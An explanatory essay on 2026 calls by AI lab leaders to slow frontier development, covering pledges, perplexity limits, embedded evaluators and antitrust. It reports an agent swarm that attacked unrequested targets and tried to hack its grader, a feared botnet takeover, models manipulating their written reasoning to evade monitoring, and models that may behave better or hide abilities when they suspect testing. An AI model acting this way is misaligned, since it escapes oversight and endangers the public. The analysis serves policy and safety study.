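Anthropic had raised the idea in June. Quartz reported that Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, warned that AI might soon design its own successors and wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, they loosely modeled this on arms control for medium-range missiles, like the agreement Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he doubted the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

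In late July, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 5 August, according to the AI Futures Project, and 1,386 by September. The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to control the pace of AI development. People could sign this without agreeing that anyone should slow down yet.

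The signers included senior leaders as well as junior staff. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

OpenAI's clearest warning about speed came within a week of its clearest demonstrations of speed. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind*, in which he wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how much is at stake. On the same day, according to Axios, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", one of its main goals. On 8 September the company revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.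 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that day, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

### What Amodei asked for

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two things had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

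The other was OpenAI's Hugging Face hack. Amodei described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The hack did little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar goals could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that every lab should act as if the hack had been its own.

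Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners called for one, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. In his view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says that he had accepted the basic danger all along and that new evidence changed his mind about timing.

He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

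1. Every leading lab gives embedded evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that each side complies.

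Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast". He hoped labs could gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead over China, and he would not accept a slowdown that exceeded that lead. The one step Anthropic took alone could help outsiders check whether a lab was keeping to a limit, but no such limit existed in September.

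### What the others agreed to

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported for Axios that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. Musk replied an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. Over the next few days other technology executives took sides, and Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected their responses for the Associated Press.

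| Leader | Response | Commitment that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace the frontier | Embedded evaluators, and no stock market listing in 2026 |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Right direction, but the details need work | None |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing", but not under the control of a few companies | None |
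| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each lab should make its own technology safe | Rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Market forces are enough | Rejected a slowdown and new laws |

Altman went furthest, saying that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because precautions such as monitoring are worth taking despite their significant drawbacks. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a huge share sale is more expensive than posting on social media, which makes it stronger evidence of sincerity, but OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic and may have had other reasons to wait.

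Musk's reply shocked many people in the industry, according to Berkowitz, because he had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown. But he had signed the 2023 pause letter while setting up xAI, so his agreement in principle wasn't new and was a poor guide to what he would do. That summer he had suggested that competitors spend a week or two checking each other's new models for problems. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to test AI in areas that affect national security. Either plan could delay a release without slowing the research behind it.

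### Disputes over who should set the pace

David Sacks, a former Trump official and a critic of the slowdown, responded that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a trick for the election season. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A lab that slowed down alone would give useful evidence of its sincerity, but refusing would prove less, because a lab in a stag hunt can honestly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

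The media scholar Dave Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei puts his ambitions ahead of his fears, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its rivals to adopt tests that it already uses. He also thinks that an industry should not design its own oversight. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them inside banks. Without similar legal backing, he expects embedded evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

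Karpf was far from alone in distrusting the companies. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, called this distrust the critical barrier to oversight and wrote that few people trust safety advocates from inside the industry either. Barack Obama and Kamala Harris demanded public oversight, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, answers part of this criticism. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wants the government to be able to block both the release and the internal training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. A company that wanted only light or friendly regulation would have little reason to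 ask for any of this. Anthropic could still gain, since a large company can afford the required tests more easily than a small one.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further, with a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That is a remarkable promise from the head of a public company, but Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

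Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible. A pause would allow more time and show China that America was serious about a deal. If talks failed, American labs could resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland agrees that this is possible but expects it to take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Their disagreement about a pause therefore depends heavily on how hard they think alignment is.

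### What the labs did by early December

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected a slowdown two weeks before the signing, which suggests that they did not expect the accord to slow them down.

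Development remained fast that fall. In November METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators Anthropic had let in, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI was much of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 29 November, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, although Hassabis had endorsed an essay that named self-improvement as a main reason to slow down.

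Anthropic had also said that AI was now dramatically speeding up its research. Its safety policy can require the company to delay when this happens, but not while a careless rival is close.

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial share sale on record. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters that day and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon was one of the speakers.

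Eleven days later, Amodei's second essay described several steps that Anthropic had taken alone:

- It postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if safety and security had not improved enough.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and some launches slipped as a result.
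- It moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and began moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

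The delay probably does much less to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland used a model to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, but thinks this is a slight underestimate. A delay can therefore do a lab serious commercial harm while giving the rest of the world very little extra time. The fixes and the extra safety staff may be worth more than the postponement.

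The 14-day wait has a larger effect in Lifland's model, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the takeoff. It delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommends that Congress start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

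Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does a simpler calculation. If the world is six more generations of Claude away from an AI that nobody can stop, and nothing advances during the waits, those waits add up to 84 days. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

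His more serious objection is that Amodei thinks a much longer wait would be right but will not adopt it unless competitors do too. Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race. The gap gives a rough idea of how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be on its own. The company's shares nonetheless closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though other news may have helped.

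OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman write that people's control over the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the labs to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability. Pachocki had called for industry-wide limits a week earlier.

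This was at least more definite than the September statements. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing means. By the end of the month, one lab had proposed a waiting period and another a ceiling on capability. Anthropic was applying a much weaker form of its proposal, while OpenAI's required other labs to agree. OpenAI's clearest slowdown was still its August pause, which came before the September statements.

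### Why the leaders called for a slowdown

The argument that AI could kill everyone cannot by itself explain why the leaders acted in 2026, because Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk had accepted it for years. It may still have mattered, since Zuckerberg and Huang saw the same hack and rapid progress, and neither changed his position. Perhaps events persuade only leaders who already take the danger seriously. But six people are too few to be sure, and their interests also differ, most obviously Huang's, whose company sells chips to all the labs.

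The timing of Anthropic's calls for a slower pace best fits faster progress as the cause. In June, before the hack, the company asked for an option to slow down because AI was beginning to speed up its own development. The employees gave the same reason in July, and Amodei gave it again in September. At OpenAI, the hack is the better explanation, since the company paused much of its work within weeks of it. Amodei used the hack as evidence of what faster progress could lead to, so the two causes probably strengthened each other.

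Pressure from staff may explain why Amodei published when he did. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, linked the essay to Coxon's resignation on the day it appeared. But Amodei had signed the employees' letter weeks earlier, so the resignation did not cause his support for pacing. He does think employees can influence a lab. In his second essay, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. If he is right, the departures of safety researchers in 2026 put similar pressure on Anthropic.

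The approaching election is another possible reason for the timing. The essay appeared 52 days before the midterms, while legislators were urging the House Speaker to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. But Anthropic had begun in June, and it announced its most expensive steps almost four weeks after the vote, when an election tactic would no longer have been useful. Fear of regulation could have outlasted the campaign, because the next Congress could also pass laws, and much of the second essay proposes one.

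Commercial interest has a similar problem as an explanation. Anthropic was ahead in September, so a slowdown that froze the ranking would have suited it, but that does not explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since both were behind. A rule for everyone could still appeal to them by relieving each lab of the pressure to cut back on safety, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue. A leader can want that relief and also sincerely fear AI. Commercial interest explains the size of Anthropic's steps better than their direction, because a company worried about its rivals would choose 14 days over 60.

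The timing suggests that faster progress and the hack were the main causes, and that the resignation and the election affected when the leaders spoke. Anthropic's decision in January could provide better evidence. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic still extends its delay because its safeguards are not ready, it will be much harder to believe that commercial interest was the main motive. If Anthropic starts training on schedule, outsiders will have to rely on the evaluators to know whether the safeguards were ready.

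## Pledges to slow down if rivals do, and ways to check them

Anthropic has adopted, on its own, a 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research. Amodei wants the law to make every lab wait much longer. A leader in that position needs to know what the other labs will do.

### How much trust a lab needs

In the stag hunt at the start, a lab gets 4 if both labs slow down, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, the lab's average payoffs are:

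- Slowing down: 4p
- Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p

Slowing down is better for a leader when p, the probability that the rival also slows down, is above two thirds. A leader who is only 60 percent sure that the rival will slow down has an expected payoff of 2.4 from slowing down and 2.6 from racing.

Penalties for racing reduce how sure a lab must be that its rival will slow down before it does better by slowing down too. If a lab loses one unit of payoff for racing while its rival slows down, the required chance that the rival slows down falls from 67 to 50 percent. If a lab loses one unit for racing whatever its rival does, the required chance falls to 33 percent.

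Inspection also protects the lab that keeps its word. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of catching a racing lab early enough for the other lab to start racing too, so that both get 2. Slowing down is then worth 4p + 2q(1 − p), and racing is worth (3 − q)p + 2(1 − p). The table shows how likely the rival must be to slow down for slowing down to be the better choice. The last column uses the original prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 5.

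| Chance of catching a racing lab in time | If racing alone pays 3 | If racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Never enough |
| 25% | 55% | Never enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

If inspectors catch half of all cheats in time, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game in which trust can work. Catching them late does not help, which is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that restraint is harder to sustain when developers hide their models.

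### The pledges so far

A conditional pledge is a promise to slow down or stop if named rivals do the same. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a related promise. The charter warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions, and says that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. It suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

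OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values, so it can avoid ever acting on this promise without breaking it. The clause has had no visible effect on OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic. In late 2026, Anthropic was ahead on some measures and both companies thought AI was close to automating AI research, but they were still competing.

Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, Hassabis said he thought so. The condition is so hard to meet that his answer commits him to very little. In November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to say the same. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke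 it.

Campaigners have asked for firmer promises, because a rival cannot plan around a remark in an interview. To be usable, a written pledge would have to settle five matters:

- Which labs must join. If five labs must all sign and each is independently 90 percent likely to, the pledge has only a 59 percent chance of taking effect. Requiring three labs raises this to 73 percent but leaves two free to catch up.
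- What triggers the slowdown, such as a score on an agreed test.
- What stops. A lab that stops releasing models can still train them, and a lab that stops training large models can still look for better methods.
- How long the slowdown lasts, or what a lab must show before it resumes.
- Who judges whether the trigger has occurred and whether each lab is complying.

Anthropic's safety policy specifies when a delay would end, but Anthropic itself judges whether its competitors' precautions are good enough. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki proposed a different judge in June 2026, an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary.

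The wording of a pledge matters too, because two labs that each promise to stop once the other has stopped can both keep their promises and race forever. A pledge avoids this if it takes effect for everyone on the same day, after the last required lab has signed. Labs also need to know that their rivals see the need for such a deal. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

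### Limiting compute or research

Compute is the easiest thing to limit, because chips and power lines are hard to hide. AI safety laws in California and New York identify the most advanced models by a training threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, but that threshold now misses many of them. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models"). Jared Kaplan thinks a lab might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding the threshold in any single run.

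Labs still need enormous compute for experiments, generating training data and training models with rewards (reinforcement learning). A limit on all the compute a lab uses for capability research, like the 5 percent the AI Futures Project suggests, would therefore be harder to get around than a limit on one training run. But inspectors would have to decide what counts as capability research. Labs could also get more out of the compute they were allowed, especially if AI helped them find more efficient methods.

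A limit on capability avoids both problems by measuring what a model can do. But it is hard to find a measure that labs cannot easily manipulate and that gives warning before a model becomes dangerous.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the first word of a two-word passage a probability of one half and the second a probability of one eighth. Together they have a probability of one sixteenth, the same as if the model had twice chosen among four equally likely words, so its perplexity is 4. A better model that gave each word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better.

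In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on 22 November and proposed using loss for shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

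Each lab would adopt the same series of limits on how low a model's loss could fall, and would promise not to pass one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the first limit were 0.75, GPT-6.2 Astra would be within it, at 0.761. An unreleased OpenAI model from November would be past it, at 0.732, so OpenAI would have to show that it could still monitor such a model before going further. A lab can measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins, which is before a model learns to act on its abilities. The loss also keeps falling after a model has reached the top score on ordinary tests.

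OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Labs look for misbehavior partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. In September, Fortune (2026) reported Pachocki's warning that this method was becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. The limit OpenAI wants might therefore take effect soon.

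### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models too. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares the losses of four older OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

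| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

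Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. At those rates, a gain of 20 points would take 2.9 years under a cap instead of 1.5. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown to expect. He doubts that the result carries over directly to the leading labs, which would presumably work harder on everything else if perplexity were capped.

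Kaplan's second objection is that labs could make their losses look worse with almost no sacrifice, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining (the training in which a model learns to predict text). Customers do not pay for a low loss, but to lower a capability score, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be as capable as any other model, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter.

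The third objection is that a limit could make AI less safe by pushing labs towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can teach a model to get high scores instead of doing what its developers want. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models whose later training took place at about the same time, misbehavior scores fell with size, from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest was the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better only for that reason. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also accepts OpenAI's point that models with lower losses can do more without writing down their reasoning, though he expects the models that monitor them to improve too.

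Labs would also need to measure loss the same way. They use different texts and divide them into different units, a problem the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). This seems solvable, since Ivanov corrected for the units and got much the same result with code as with ordinary web text.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks AI's share of the research and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as performance. Several measures would be harder to manipulate than one, but would give labs more to argue about.

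Anthropic's preference for capability scores does not look especially self-serving, because a limit on scores might well stop Anthropic first. Its best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI's unreleased model has no published score. Anthropic's best released model scored 179.4, so a rule that covered only released models would understate Anthropic's capability by 6.9 points.

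### What embedded evaluators can see

Outsiders can check unreleased models only by working inside the labs. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

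OpenAI has let in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each to work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If two labs were three months apart, a month's delay would keep a rival from learning of a broken promise for a third of the time that separates them.

Evaluators with broad access would probably notice a large forbidden training run, because it would occupy many chips and people for weeks. They could more easily miss work outside their agreed scope, a secret project in rented data centers, or a more efficient training method that only a few researchers knew about. They could also underestimate a model that recognized their tests and hid its abilities. METR works at both companies, so if both allowed it, METR could in principle tell each one, without revealing secrets, whether the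 other was keeping to a limit.

### Checking other countries

Governments are unlikely to give a rival's inspectors the access that METR has. Researchers have therefore proposed agreements between the United States and China that rely on tracking AI chips and checking what they are used for. Tracking is feasible partly because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and the largest data centers are visible from space. But smuggled chips and those already sold are harder to find, and counting chips does not reveal whether they are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model.

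To check whether a rival is keeping its pledge, inspectors could require a data center to keep records of its work, then rerun a sample of that work on trusted machines. Chips could also be built to report their location or block their own use in very large training runs. These methods need more development, and each side would want proof that they could not leak its secrets or serve as a hidden off switch. The two governments have not agreed to inspect each other's data centers.

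More efficient training makes checking harder because it lets developers use fewer chips. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, 100,000 chips need about 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ calculations. In the same time, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵, the lower threshold that Anthropic has recommended for American law. Inspectors would have to watch many more buildings to catch runs of that size.

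### Whether American labs may agree to slow down

American labs may lawfully join in asking Congress to limit the pace of AI development, but agreeing on a limit among themselves is legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors that does nothing but limit output much like price fixing. Concern for safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe structures.

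An earlier case was even closer to an AI slowdown. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. An AI slowdown would also involve rivals agreeing to hold back research, though it might protect the public, whereas the carmakers' delay harmed it.

Antitrust law allows a lab to slow down on its own, so Pachocki's plan for each lab to adopt limits individually may be legally safer. But if each lab's promise depends on the others', a court might still treat the promises as an agreement. Common safety standards have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge, because courts usually weigh their benefits to competition against the harm.

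Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a slowdown or by exempting agreements on one from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what cooperation on safety the law allows. Gan's distinction between agreements on the pace of research and agreements on prices or output may be hard to maintain, because labs that jointly delay a stronger model also protect one another's existing products from competition. Congress could limit that danger by requiring a regulator to approve each agreement and by having the exemption expire after a fixed time.
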